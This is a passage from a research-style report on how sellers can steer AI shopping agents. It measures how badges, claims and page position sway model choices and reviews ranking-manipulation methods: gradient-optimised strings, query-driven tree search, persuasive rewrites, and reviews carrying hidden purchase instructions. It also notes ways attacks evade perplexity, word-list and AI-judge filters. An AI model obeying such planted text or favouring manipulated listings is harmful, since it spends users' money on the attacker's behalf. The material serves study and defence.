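Punishment is the hardest premise to assess because the maximum penalties are high but the usual ones seem much lower. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of its rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a seller posted ten fake reviews and paid the maximum for each, the attack in the worked example would become unprofitable once the chance of being caught reached 1.8%. But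 the FTC's first step in enforcing the rule was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). Large companies can pay much more. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, broke shipping promises and misled customers about its supply chains.

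Small sellers abroad are harder to fine. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found US trademark records for about 70% of the products in their sample, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. The platform's own penalties probably matter more to such sellers, but they came late. Amazon deleted about half the reviews of the products in the study, after more than 100 days on average, while half the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Platforms do remove many fake reviews. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that more than one in ten of the reviews Trustpilot received in the previous year were fake. Sellers stop benefiting once the reviews are removed, but they keep what they have already earned.

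Warning labels could be a stronger penalty. The CMA, Britain's consumer regulator, got Google to commit to putting them on the profiles of UK businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews. A shopping agent that reads such a label might stop choosing the business, so a business with more sales at stake would lose more.

Platforms don't always gain from strict policing. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated that Amazon would lose slightly more revenue than it gained if it eliminated fake reviews and the distrust they cause. Their revised version (2025) concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentive to act is still limited because it loses the inflated sales when it removes fake reviews quietly, without making shoppers trust the remaining ones. Shopping agents could strengthen that incentive if steered purchases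 lead to more returns and complaints, as Mo and colleagues expected.

Steering may also be harder to detect than fake reviews. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a small pool of paid reviewers, so their products share reviewers unusually often. Using this pattern alone, He et al. correctly classified about 82% of products by whether their sellers had bought fake reviews. A seller who plants an instruction in a single review, or in its own listing, doesn't create that pattern, but does leave text on the page that the platform can search for.

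Search spam costs even less. A spammer publishes large numbers of low-quality pages and earns money when people click on their adverts or affiliate links. If a search engine removes the pages, the spammer loses future visitors but usually keeps the money already earned, and can start again on a new site. An affiliate who fills buying guides with text aimed at shopping agents takes a similar risk, while an established marketplace seller could lose an account with years of genuine reviews and stock tied to it. These differences suggest that steering is most likely to come from outside websites and short-lived seller accounts, especially for popular products with high markups.

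## What wording and placement are worth when an AI chooses

Researchers have used mock shops to measure how much a seller can raise its selection rate or price by influencing a shopping agent. They have mostly tested *cues*, short pieces of listing content such as best-seller claims or badges, rather than hidden commands. An agent that can't check a claim reads the same words whether the claim is true or invented, so the measurements apply to both honest selling and steering.

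### Eight products on one page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES. They took eight real Amazon listings for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines, and arranged each set in two rows of four. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash (all released in 2025), received a screenshot and a request to pick something that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each product type, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products carried "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags. Because the tags were assigned at random, their effect on the agent's choices could be separated from the effect of product quality.

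To separate the effects, the researchers used a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product a score, *U*, by adding up what its features are worth to the agent:

*U* = position + badges + *b*₁ ln(price) + *b*₂ (rating) + *b*₃ ln(number of reviews) + *q*,

where *q* covers whatever else is appealing about the product, such as its brand. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is that product's share of the total after exponentiating every score:

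*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

A feature that adds *b* to the score therefore multiplies the odds of a sale by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and raises a 10% selection rate to 24.3%. The same badge raises a 10% rate to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowers a 10% rate slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

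The model can also express a badge as a price. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for ln(price) is −1.623. If the seller multiplies the price by λ, the badge and the higher price cancel out when

1.060 − 1.623 ln λ = 0, so ln λ = 0.653 and λ = exp(0.653) ≈ 1.92.

The seller could charge about 92% more, or $96 for a $50 product, without making the product less appealing. The table gives the same conversion for other features.

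| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

The largest figures are the least certain. About two-thirds of the altered prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original, so few listings cost nearly twice as much as usual. The 92% figure is therefore reliable only if the fitted curve keeps the same shape at those high prices.

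With all three models, an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating is worth at least a quarter of its price, which helps explain why sellers buy five-star reviews.

Sellers can rewrite their own product titles, though they can't award themselves an "Overall Pick" badge. Allouah and colleagues picked one product of each type at random and gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of rival products. They asked it to write a title that would appeal more to an AI buyer, without making up features. The new titles raised the selection rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 75% of the combinations of product type and model, the change was not statistically significant. But one desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title added the word "large" and moved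 "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The same title gained only 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With the 10,000 sessions and $10 margin from the earlier example, the average gains would be worth about $2,700 to $5,600. That is less than the $10,000 from doubling the selection rate, but an honest title costs almost nothing and carries no risk of punishment. In the test, each seller had one attempt, and rivals' titles stayed the same.

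### Pricing a cue directly

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the price of a cue without fitting a curve. They showed an agent two pairs of headphones, or two coffee machines, with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One description included an extra sentence, such as a best-seller claim. The researchers then raised the price of that product in steps, from 0 to 26% above the other. The cue's *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium at which the agent chooses the product at most half the time.

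The audit used 1,152 trials for each cue (six product pairs at eight price levels, with 24 repetitions of each combination) and 113,472 trials in total across seven models. The product with the cue appeared first in half the trials, and each product in a pair carried the cue equally often, so that an agent's preference for a particular position or product would not be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

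At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the claim "chosen by over 10,000 customers" every time, and almost every time when the added text was a neutral factual sentence instead. The neutral sentence lost its advantage when the headphones cost about 2% more, while the best-seller claim kept its advantage up to a premium of 12.9%. In all, six kinds of added text won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the premium that cancelled their advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

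A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose

*S*(*g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* − *kg*))),

where *c* is the pull of the cue, *k* is the agent's sensitivity to price and *g* is the premium in percent. Let *k* be 2. A weak cue with *c* = 3 wins 95% of trials at equal prices, and a strong one with *c* = 40 wins practically all of them. The selection rate can't go above 100%, so the two look much the same. But the price-equivalent is *c*/*k*, which is 1.5% for the weak cue and 20% for the strong one.

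GPT-4o chose headphones with "only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials at equal prices, but this scarcity claim offset a price difference of only 1.6%, no more than the neutral sentence did. When two products are otherwise the same, any small difference can decide the choice, but a small price difference then outweighs it. A statement about returns had a weaker effect on selection rates but offset a much larger price difference. GPT-4o chose headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep over headphones that "1 out of 10 buyers" returns in only 72% of trials, yet it preferred them until they cost 22.3% more. Selection rates alone would therefore make the scarcity claim look more effective than the statement about returns.

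Specific, relevant claims were worth much more than vague or irrelevant ones. For coffee machines, "a popular choice" was worth 1.1%, while a claim to be the number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. A recommendation from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%.

For the $90 coffee machine described earlier, 21.4% is about $19. After the platform's 15% commission, the seller would keep about $16 of that, which would more than double its $13.50 margin. The low-stock claim, worth 1.5% on coffee machines, would add about $1.

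These percentages are rough. Rewording the shopping request changed the values of strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points. The 12.9% for the best-seller claim is an average across six pairs of headphones, whose individual results ranged from 10.0% to more than 26%. The order of the social-proof claims, from weak to strong, held up under rewording, so the gap between a cue worth $1 and one worth $15 or $20 is more reliable than either figure.

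### Large differences between models

The same sentence can be worth a lot with one agent and almost nothing with another. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones. Its second column shows how often each model still chose a product with no cue when it cost 10% more than an otherwise identical one.

| Model | Kept the pricier product | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Best-seller, 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Low stock |
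|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Nova Micro's high figures reflect its indifference to price. It kept the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, and dividing by such a small *k* can make even a modest cue appear to offset a huge premium. Claude Sonnet, by contrast, was more likely to choose products with expert recommendations when prices were equal, but it reacted so sharply to price that the recommendations were worth only 1.6%.

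*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) also estimates what wording is worth, using an invented skincare brand that competed with a well-known one. When the products had identical specifications, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. The invented brand won 73.3% of the time when it added claims of authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, but only 11.6% of the time with scarcity claims. Chu and Hou estimate that the authority claims were worth 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. They tested wording and price in separate experiments, so this comparison is less direct than the audit's. More aggressive authority claims raised the invented brand's success rate from 68.8% to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini but cut it from 55.0% to 8.8% with Claude Sonnet.

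The audit's 21% and the 92% from ACES are hard to compare because the models, cues and shops all differed. Matched pairs may also make price unusually important. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two product pages. Being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by GPT-5 by 24.5 percentage points in ordinary pairs and by 75.5 points when the ratings were equal. A cue might therefore offset a larger price difference in a real shop, where products differ in many ways. But cues also had less influence in ordinary pairs, where they moved GPT-5's choices by 13.4 points, compared with 53.3 points when price and rating were equal.

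Newer models still respond to cues. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy groceries in a mock shop. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company, and chose between two products in each of six categories. When one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. When the shop had already selected a product, they kept it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with it.

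More reasoning therefore doesn't protect users from every kind of influence. But the 98% is weak evidence of how much extra the agents would have paid, because the price audit showed that such near-perfect selection rates are uninformative. A later poster on ACES by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that platform endorsements help a product and sponsorship tags hurt it.

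### What a better place is worth

Platforms can sell a better position on the page, which can matter as much as a badge. According to the ACES estimates, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. It would choose the same product five to six times as often in the second or third place of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right-hand half. So no single slot is best for every agent, and a seller who pays for one may not know which models will be used to shop there.

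A model update can also change which slot is best. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. Some products' selection rates shifted by about 25 percentage points, although their listings had not changed.

Buecheler and colleagues found a weaker preference for the first option. Across the main tests, GPT-4o chose it in 56.3% of trials, rising to about 65% when the cues were weak. Being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price with the price-sensitive models, but 14.0% with GPT-4o mini. If the researchers alternated the order, an agent that always picks the first option would also choose each product half the time, so a 50% selection rate doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent.

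Other experiments differ on which position is best. Most of the models that Cherep and colleagues tested tended to choose the second product they viewed when ratings were equal, while GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first almost regardless of what was on the page. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which tested how agents choose software tools rather than products, reports that OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first of two neutral listings in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude did so in only 21%. Order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no other basis for choosing.

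Position can also determine which products an agent examines. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people, and a low rank had less effect on whether they opened a listing. They were least likely to open listings ranked in the middle. A seller near the bottom of a long page may therefore have a better chance with an agent than with a person.

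Whether a better position is worth paying for depends on how the agent reads the shop. On the ACES web page, a "Sponsored" tag reduces a product's chance of being chosen by much less than a good position increases it. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row would raise that chance from 4.5% to about 24% with the tag, or to 27% without it.

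But Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents the same products as a plain text list, as a product catalogue might. There, the tag cut a 10% selection rate to 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.8% with GPT-4.1. First place in the list multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a product by about 2.9 compared with last place. That isn't enough to make up for the tag, because a product GPT-4.1 chose 10% of the time in last place without the tag would be chosen about 5% of the time in first place with it. Sellers facing agents like this have a reason to avoid labelled advertising and look for unlabelled ways to influence them.

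### Is it a mistake to follow a best-seller claim?

A person who knows little about coffee machines can reasonably buy the one that 10,000 others bought. Buecheler and colleagues similarly argue that a high price-equivalent doesn't prove that an agent is irrational, because the figure combines the information in a cue with the effect of the cue's presentation. Whether the response is a mistake depends on what the claim reveals about the product and what the user pays for it.

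A claim reveals less when bad sellers can copy it. Suppose half of all coffee machines are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones carry a best-seller claim. A machine with the claim is then good with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%,

and the agent is right to prefer it to one picked at random. If the sellers of poor machines learn that the claim works and 60% of them start using it, the probability falls back to 50%. The claim then tells the agent nothing, even though the wording hasn't changed. A platform's badge holds up better because sellers can't type it into their own listings. The ACES badges were random, but the agents had no way of knowing that, so treating "Overall Pick" as a good sign was a reasonable guess. The fabricated clinical trials are different. An agent with web access could look for the trial before recommending a product because of it.

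If two machines have the same price and rating, choosing the best-seller also doesn't harm the user, even if the agent does so 98% of the time. The harm starts when the agent pays more because of the claim. GPT-4o's acceptance of an extra $19 on a $90 machine is therefore more worrying than its perfect selection rate at equal prices. Some buyers might gladly pay that for a popular model, but the agent had no evidence that this one would.

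Its response to the statement about returns is harder to defend. If nine out of ten buyers keep a pair of headphones, one in ten returns it, so the two descriptions state the same fact. The difference in wording hardly justifies a premium of 22.3%, though it might justify a tie-break, since a seller who brings up returns could be hinting at a problem. Llama-3.3-70B treated the two descriptions as equal, so the mistake is avoidable.

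Preferring certain positions on the page can be sensible too, since real shops often put relevant products first. But that doesn't readily explain why Claude Sonnet 4 prefers the middle columns. Agents told to ignore position were also still influenced by it almost as much, which suggests a fault in how they choose rather than a judgment about the shop's ranking.

Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people the same pairs of products as the models and found that cues moved the people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. The cues moved Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points, but nine of the 17 models reacted less than the people did. The agents' responses depended heavily on what they knew about the user. When the researchers added that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared. In ACES, instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position and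 telling it that the user was price-sensitive removed the value of "Overall Pick" entirely. Much of the response to cues therefore seems to be a guess about what an unspecified user would want, which a user can change by stating a preference.

Popularity is also weaker evidence of quality when earlier buyers didn't make up their own minds. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents chose songs, and their choices became concentrated when they saw how many recommendations each song already had. The list put popular songs first, but most of the models showed little preference for songs near the top, so the counts probably had more influence than the order. If shopping agents behave the same way, a machine with 100,000 buyers may have gained many of them because of an early lead. An agent that treats each sale as a separate judgment of quality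 would then overrate such a machine, even when the number is accurate.

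## Product descriptions written to win AI rankings

Those price experiments used best-seller claims that the researchers wrote themselves. A seller can instead run a program that searches for wording a language model will favour, then paste the result into its listing. Most tests of such programs use a *ranker*, a model that reads a request and about ten product descriptions and returns the products in order of preference. A shopping agent makes a similar comparison when it reads a page of results.

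What the program can do depends on the seller's access to the ranker. If the seller has the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, the program can calculate which changes to the text would raise the product's rank. If the seller can only send lists to the ranker and read its answers, the program can try different versions and keep the best. A seller with neither kind of access can still ask any chatbot to rewrite the description in a style that might rank higher.

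### Calculating text from the weights

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They asked Llama-2 to recommend an affordable coffee machine from ten invented ones, and tried to promote a $199 cold-brew machine that it almost never recommended. They added a row of placeholder symbols to that machine's listing, and their program replaced the symbols one at a time to make the answer more likely to begin with the machine's name. The program chose replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would alter the output. After 100 rounds, the added text was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, and Llama-2 put the $199 machine first.

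That result depended on keeping the products in a fixed order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list in 200 further runs, the text improved the machine's rank in about 40% of them and made no difference in most of the rest. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the text lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The text became much more robust when they also shuffled the products while searching for the text.

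Later programs tried to make the text less conspicuous. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) penalised unnatural wording and giveaway words such as "recommend", and reported an average rank of 1.46 out of ten with Llama-3.1-8B. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) retested the method with shuffled lists and found average ranks of 5.2 to 7.3 on the same model, depending on the type of product. Random placement would average 5.5. The paper's own method, Rank Anything First (RAF), averaged 3.3 to 4.4.

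### Searching by trial and error

Few sellers have access to the weights of the model behind a commercial agent, so methods that need only the model's answers are a more realistic threat. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had one model draft an argument for a product and append it to the description. Their program then checked the new ranking, revised the argument and tried again. Some of the arguments resembled a shopper's reasoning and others a customer review. The best version put the target product first in 80.3% of trials, averaged across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

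The target in that test was always the last product in the retrieved list, which gave it the most room to rise. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same program against GPT-4o-mini, allowing up to five revisions. The target reached first place in 33% of cases with reasoning text and 56% with review text.

Trial and error can also work on newer models. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) includes excerpts from a run against Claude Sonnet 5, in which an attacking model edited text attached to the links on a web page. One version repeated a ranking claim so often that the promoted business dropped out of the recommendations. The attacking model guessed that the repetition looked like spam and removed it, and the business ranked first with the next version. Because this run was selected, it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

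### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

These success rates come from different products, prompts and models. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods the same way. The researchers used 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and made each item the target once, for a total of 729 targets. The ranker received the same prompt each time and ranked each list in ten random orders, with and without the edit. The researchers then took the target's median rank.

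They measured success as *normalised rank gain*. If a target moves from rank *r*₁ to rank *r*₂ in a list of *L* items, then

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (*L* − 1).

If a product rises from eighth to third in a list of ten, its gain is (8 − 3) / (10 − 1) = 5/9, or about 0.56. A product that moves from last to first has a gain of 1, and one that falls has a negative gain. The table shows average gains with Llama-3.1-8B, the main ranker.

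| Method | What the writer used | Gain | Places in a list of ten | Targets moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's program (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| One persuasive addition, without feedback | Neither | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Best plain rewrite | Neither | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
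| Tree search | Queries | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |

In the tree search, an attacking model proposed several additions to the description and the ranker scored each one. The program kept the best five, had the model write three variations of each and repeated this for up to five levels. This took an average of 74 rankings per product. The best plain rewrite came from a single request asking GPT-4o-mini to combine several styles, such as adding statistics and quotations and using a confident tone. Tree search did better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the two tied when GPT-4o-mini was the ranker. A seller without access to the ranker could therefore get much of the benefit.

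Without any edit, 9% of target products ranked first, and tree search raised that to 32%. If an agent always bought the top-ranked product, this increase would add 2,300 sales over the 10,000 sessions in the earlier example, or $23,000 at a $10 margin. The real figure would probably be lower, because agents also weigh prices and star ratings, and the products in this test had only names and descriptions.

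### Why having the weights did not help

The methods differed in what they could learn about the *deployed prompt*, the instructions that the platform gives its ranker. A program with access to a model's weights makes a chosen answer more likely for the exact input it is given. All three such programs used their own instructions and requests, and RAF targeted a different answer format from the one the shared prompt requested. Most of the effect disappeared when the surrounding words changed. Persuasive text is less sensitive to such changes because a claim that a blender outperforms its rivals means the same thing under any prompt.

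Tree search also had the advantage of querying the ranker with the deployed prompt in place, so it could discard additions that failed there. A single persuasive addition that the same attacking model wrote without that feedback gained less than a third as much. The additions tree search found also worked on models it had never queried, gaining 0.160 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 with Mistral-7B, but only 0.096 with GPT-4o-mini.

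An attacker with both the model's weights and the deployed prompt might do much better, but Nimase and colleagues did not test that combination. Their averages count five collections equally, although the collections differ greatly in size. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection. If every target counts equally instead, its overall gain rises from 0.026 to 0.097, which is still below the gains from tree search and the best rewrite.

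### A fivefold drop under a different test

StealthRank's result depended heavily on the scoring method. Nimase and colleagues scored the texts from its published software twice. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared test. On the collection released by Kumar and Lakkaraju, the average gain was 0.43 under the script and 0.03 under the shared test.

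The texts and the ranker were identical, so the difference came from the evaluation. StealthRank's script wrapped the request in formatting meant for an older model, Llama-2. It also listed the products and worded the query differently from the shared test, which took the median over ten product orders. Nimase and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so they could not tell which mattered most.

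Earlier claims of near-certain promotion therefore describe what happens when the attacker's conditions match the test's, and don't predict what a seller would gain on a platform whose prompt the seller hasn't seen. Comparing gains from separate papers also can't show which attack is stronger. The comparison within the shared test is more useful, because the methods came out in a similar order on all four language models. However, the size of the gains varied between models, and none of the four is close to the models people shop with in December 2026.

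### Newer rankers prefer plainer copy

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They paired each of 2,000 detailed shopping requests with ten Amazon listings and told the ranker to mark down descriptions that looked manipulative. Given a one-sentence request to improve a listing's ranking, the two best rewriters, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised products by just under 0.6 of a place on average, while GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered them by about 0.4.

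Sales language often lowered a product's ranking. Products with copy written like an advertisement dropped 1 to 2.5 places, depending on the ranker. A confident, authoritative tone lowered a product by 1.4 places with GPT-5, although a similar rewrite had raised it by about 0.7 of a place with Llama-3.1-8B in the shared test. The warning in the prompt may explain part of that difference.

Bagga and colleagues then used a program to revise the instructions behind several manipulative styles. Before revision, descriptions full of superlatives lost 4.1 places with GPT-5, and every ranker flagged all of them. After six rounds of revision, they gained 0.5 of a place and the rankers flagged fewer than 8%. The revised instructions specified a neutral tone and concrete facts. Bagga and colleagues concluded that these rankers rank better content higher, at least with the warning in place. But the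 ranker could not check the facts, so an attacker could still try to profit from specific false claims written in a neutral tone.

### What filters catch

A platform could try to remove manipulated listings before an agent reads them. One common filter measures *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For *n* words or word fragments,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(*w*ᵢ)],

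where *P*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each one. If every probability is 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Jin and colleagues measured about 30 for ordinary product text and 1,000 to 2,000 for strings calculated from weights. Their review-style text stayed close to normal. In the shared test, tree search and all the strongest rewrites made descriptions more predictable than the originals, so a perplexity filter would let them through.

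Nimase and colleagues also tried two other filters, a list of 78 promotional words and phrases and an AI judge that looked for text meant to influence a ranking system. They set the judge to flag about 6% of unedited descriptions, the same share as the word list. The table shows how much of the gain remained when a filter restored the original text of every edit it flagged.

| Text | No filter | Word list | AI judge | Either one |
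|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite in a confident tone | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Tree search, Llama-3.1-8B writing | 0.179 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen2.5-14B writing | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
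| Unedited descriptions flagged | – | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The judge flagged 31% of the combined-style rewrites but removed only about a seventh of their gain, because it mostly caught rewrites that hadn't worked. Using both filters helped a great deal but flagged one honest description in ten. The rate of false flags is also hard to control. When the researchers set the judge to flag 5% of honest text in four collections and then applied it to the fifth, it flagged as many as 43% of the unedited descriptions.

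Yu and colleagues did better by asking a model to score each text for five specific forms of persuasion, such as attacks on named rivals and stories that lead to a verdict. Their filter caught 90% of the reasoning attacks and 96% of the review attacks, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product into the top three. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. The paper lists an affiliation with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the filter.

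A filter that wrongly flags only 1.2% of honest listings still flags many of them in a large catalogue. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 listings are manipulated and the filter catches 93% of them. It would flag 930 manipulated listings and about 1,190 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged listings would be honest. The platform would need people to review the flags, or at least an appeals process.

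The filter also missed text that didn't argue, catching only 2.7% of rewrites that added made-up statistics and under 1% of those that claimed a product suited every conceivable user. These attacks were weaker, but an attacker who knew about the filter could switch to them. A length check could also be evaded. The attacks were usually more than three times as long as honest descriptions, so the check caught most of them until Yu and colleagues cut them to a normal length. However, the share that reached the top three then fell from 51% to less than 20%.

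### Manipulation and good copywriting

A filter that reads only the listing can recognise gibberish, commands and heavy-handed sales talk. But like the agents in the price experiments, it can't check whether a plausible claim is true. If two sellers promise in the same words that a coffee machine's pump lasts ten years, and only one has tested the pump, even a sophisticated filter must give both claims the same score. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identifiability gap.

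Stricter filters don't solve the problem, because honest sellers also write specific, well-organised descriptions. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from optimisation by intent rather than mechanism, and warns that over-blocking can damage answers about as much as the attacks do. Invented details can win sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), four AI buyers that reason before choosing all preferred a listing padded with fabricated features to an honest listing for the same product, far more often than chance. However, Xia and colleagues found that unsupported details raised a product's rank with Qwen2.5-7B but not significantly with GLM-5.3-Flash.

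The alternative is to compare claims with outside evidence, such as product records, buyer reviews and certification registers. Xia and colleagues built a ranking system that penalised relevant claims without such support. When it had correct labels for every claim, the share of listings with unsupported details that reached the top three fell from 65% to 43%, and honest listings kept their places. The researchers then added evidence for the same claims without changing the listings, and the share returned to 65%, which indicates that the system was responding to the evidence rather than the writing style.

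Producing those labels automatically was harder. None of the AI judges that Xia and colleagues tested met the reliability standard set in advance. The best one was right about 94% of the claims it penalised but missed 18% of the unsupported ones. Honest sellers also needed someone to have recorded the evidence for their claims. When the researchers removed the records behind true claims, honest listings were penalised too, and their share in the top three dropped by about 31 percentage points.

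## Hidden instructions and compromised agents

A review can pose as a stock notice and direct AI agents to order a different coffee machine. The agent must then decide whether to follow the instruction, as well as whether to believe the description. Checking claims against outside evidence doesn't help when the planted text makes no claim.

How long the effect lasts depends on what the attacker has changed. The operator's software normally clears an agent's history between tasks, so an agent that follows instructions planted in a review on Monday starts afresh on Tuesday. An agent is *compromised* if the attacker has altered something it keeps between tasks, such as its memory, its tools or the model itself. A compromised agent can favour the attacker's brand even in a shop whose pages contain no planted instructions.

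### Twelve harms in a simulated shop

The most detailed measurements of agents misled during a single visit come from StakeBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its simulated shop uses invented accounts, addresses and payment details. The researchers defined 12 harms, four each to users, sellers and the platform, and wrote 22 attack templates. Nine templates use direct injection, through the user's request, and 13 use indirect injection, through product reviews. Filling in each template with products from 12 categories produced 264 cases.

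Two agent systems attempted every case. NanoBrowser, a browser extension, has separate planning and navigating modules, while BrowserUse has a single agent that repeatedly reads the page and acts. Each system made three attempts per case on GPT-5 and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as completing checkout for the wrong product. GPT-5 also judged the results. Human reviewers checked a random half of the runs and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time.

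Direct injection succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs. Planted reviews succeeded less often. With NanoBrowser, they worked in 41.67% of runs on GPT-5 and 68.59% on Gemini, and with BrowserUse, in 52.99% on GPT-5 and 53.85% on Gemini. Switching models therefore changed the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, so testing the model alone would not predict how the finished agent behaves.

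The researchers recorded separately whether each attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack failed** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeded** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

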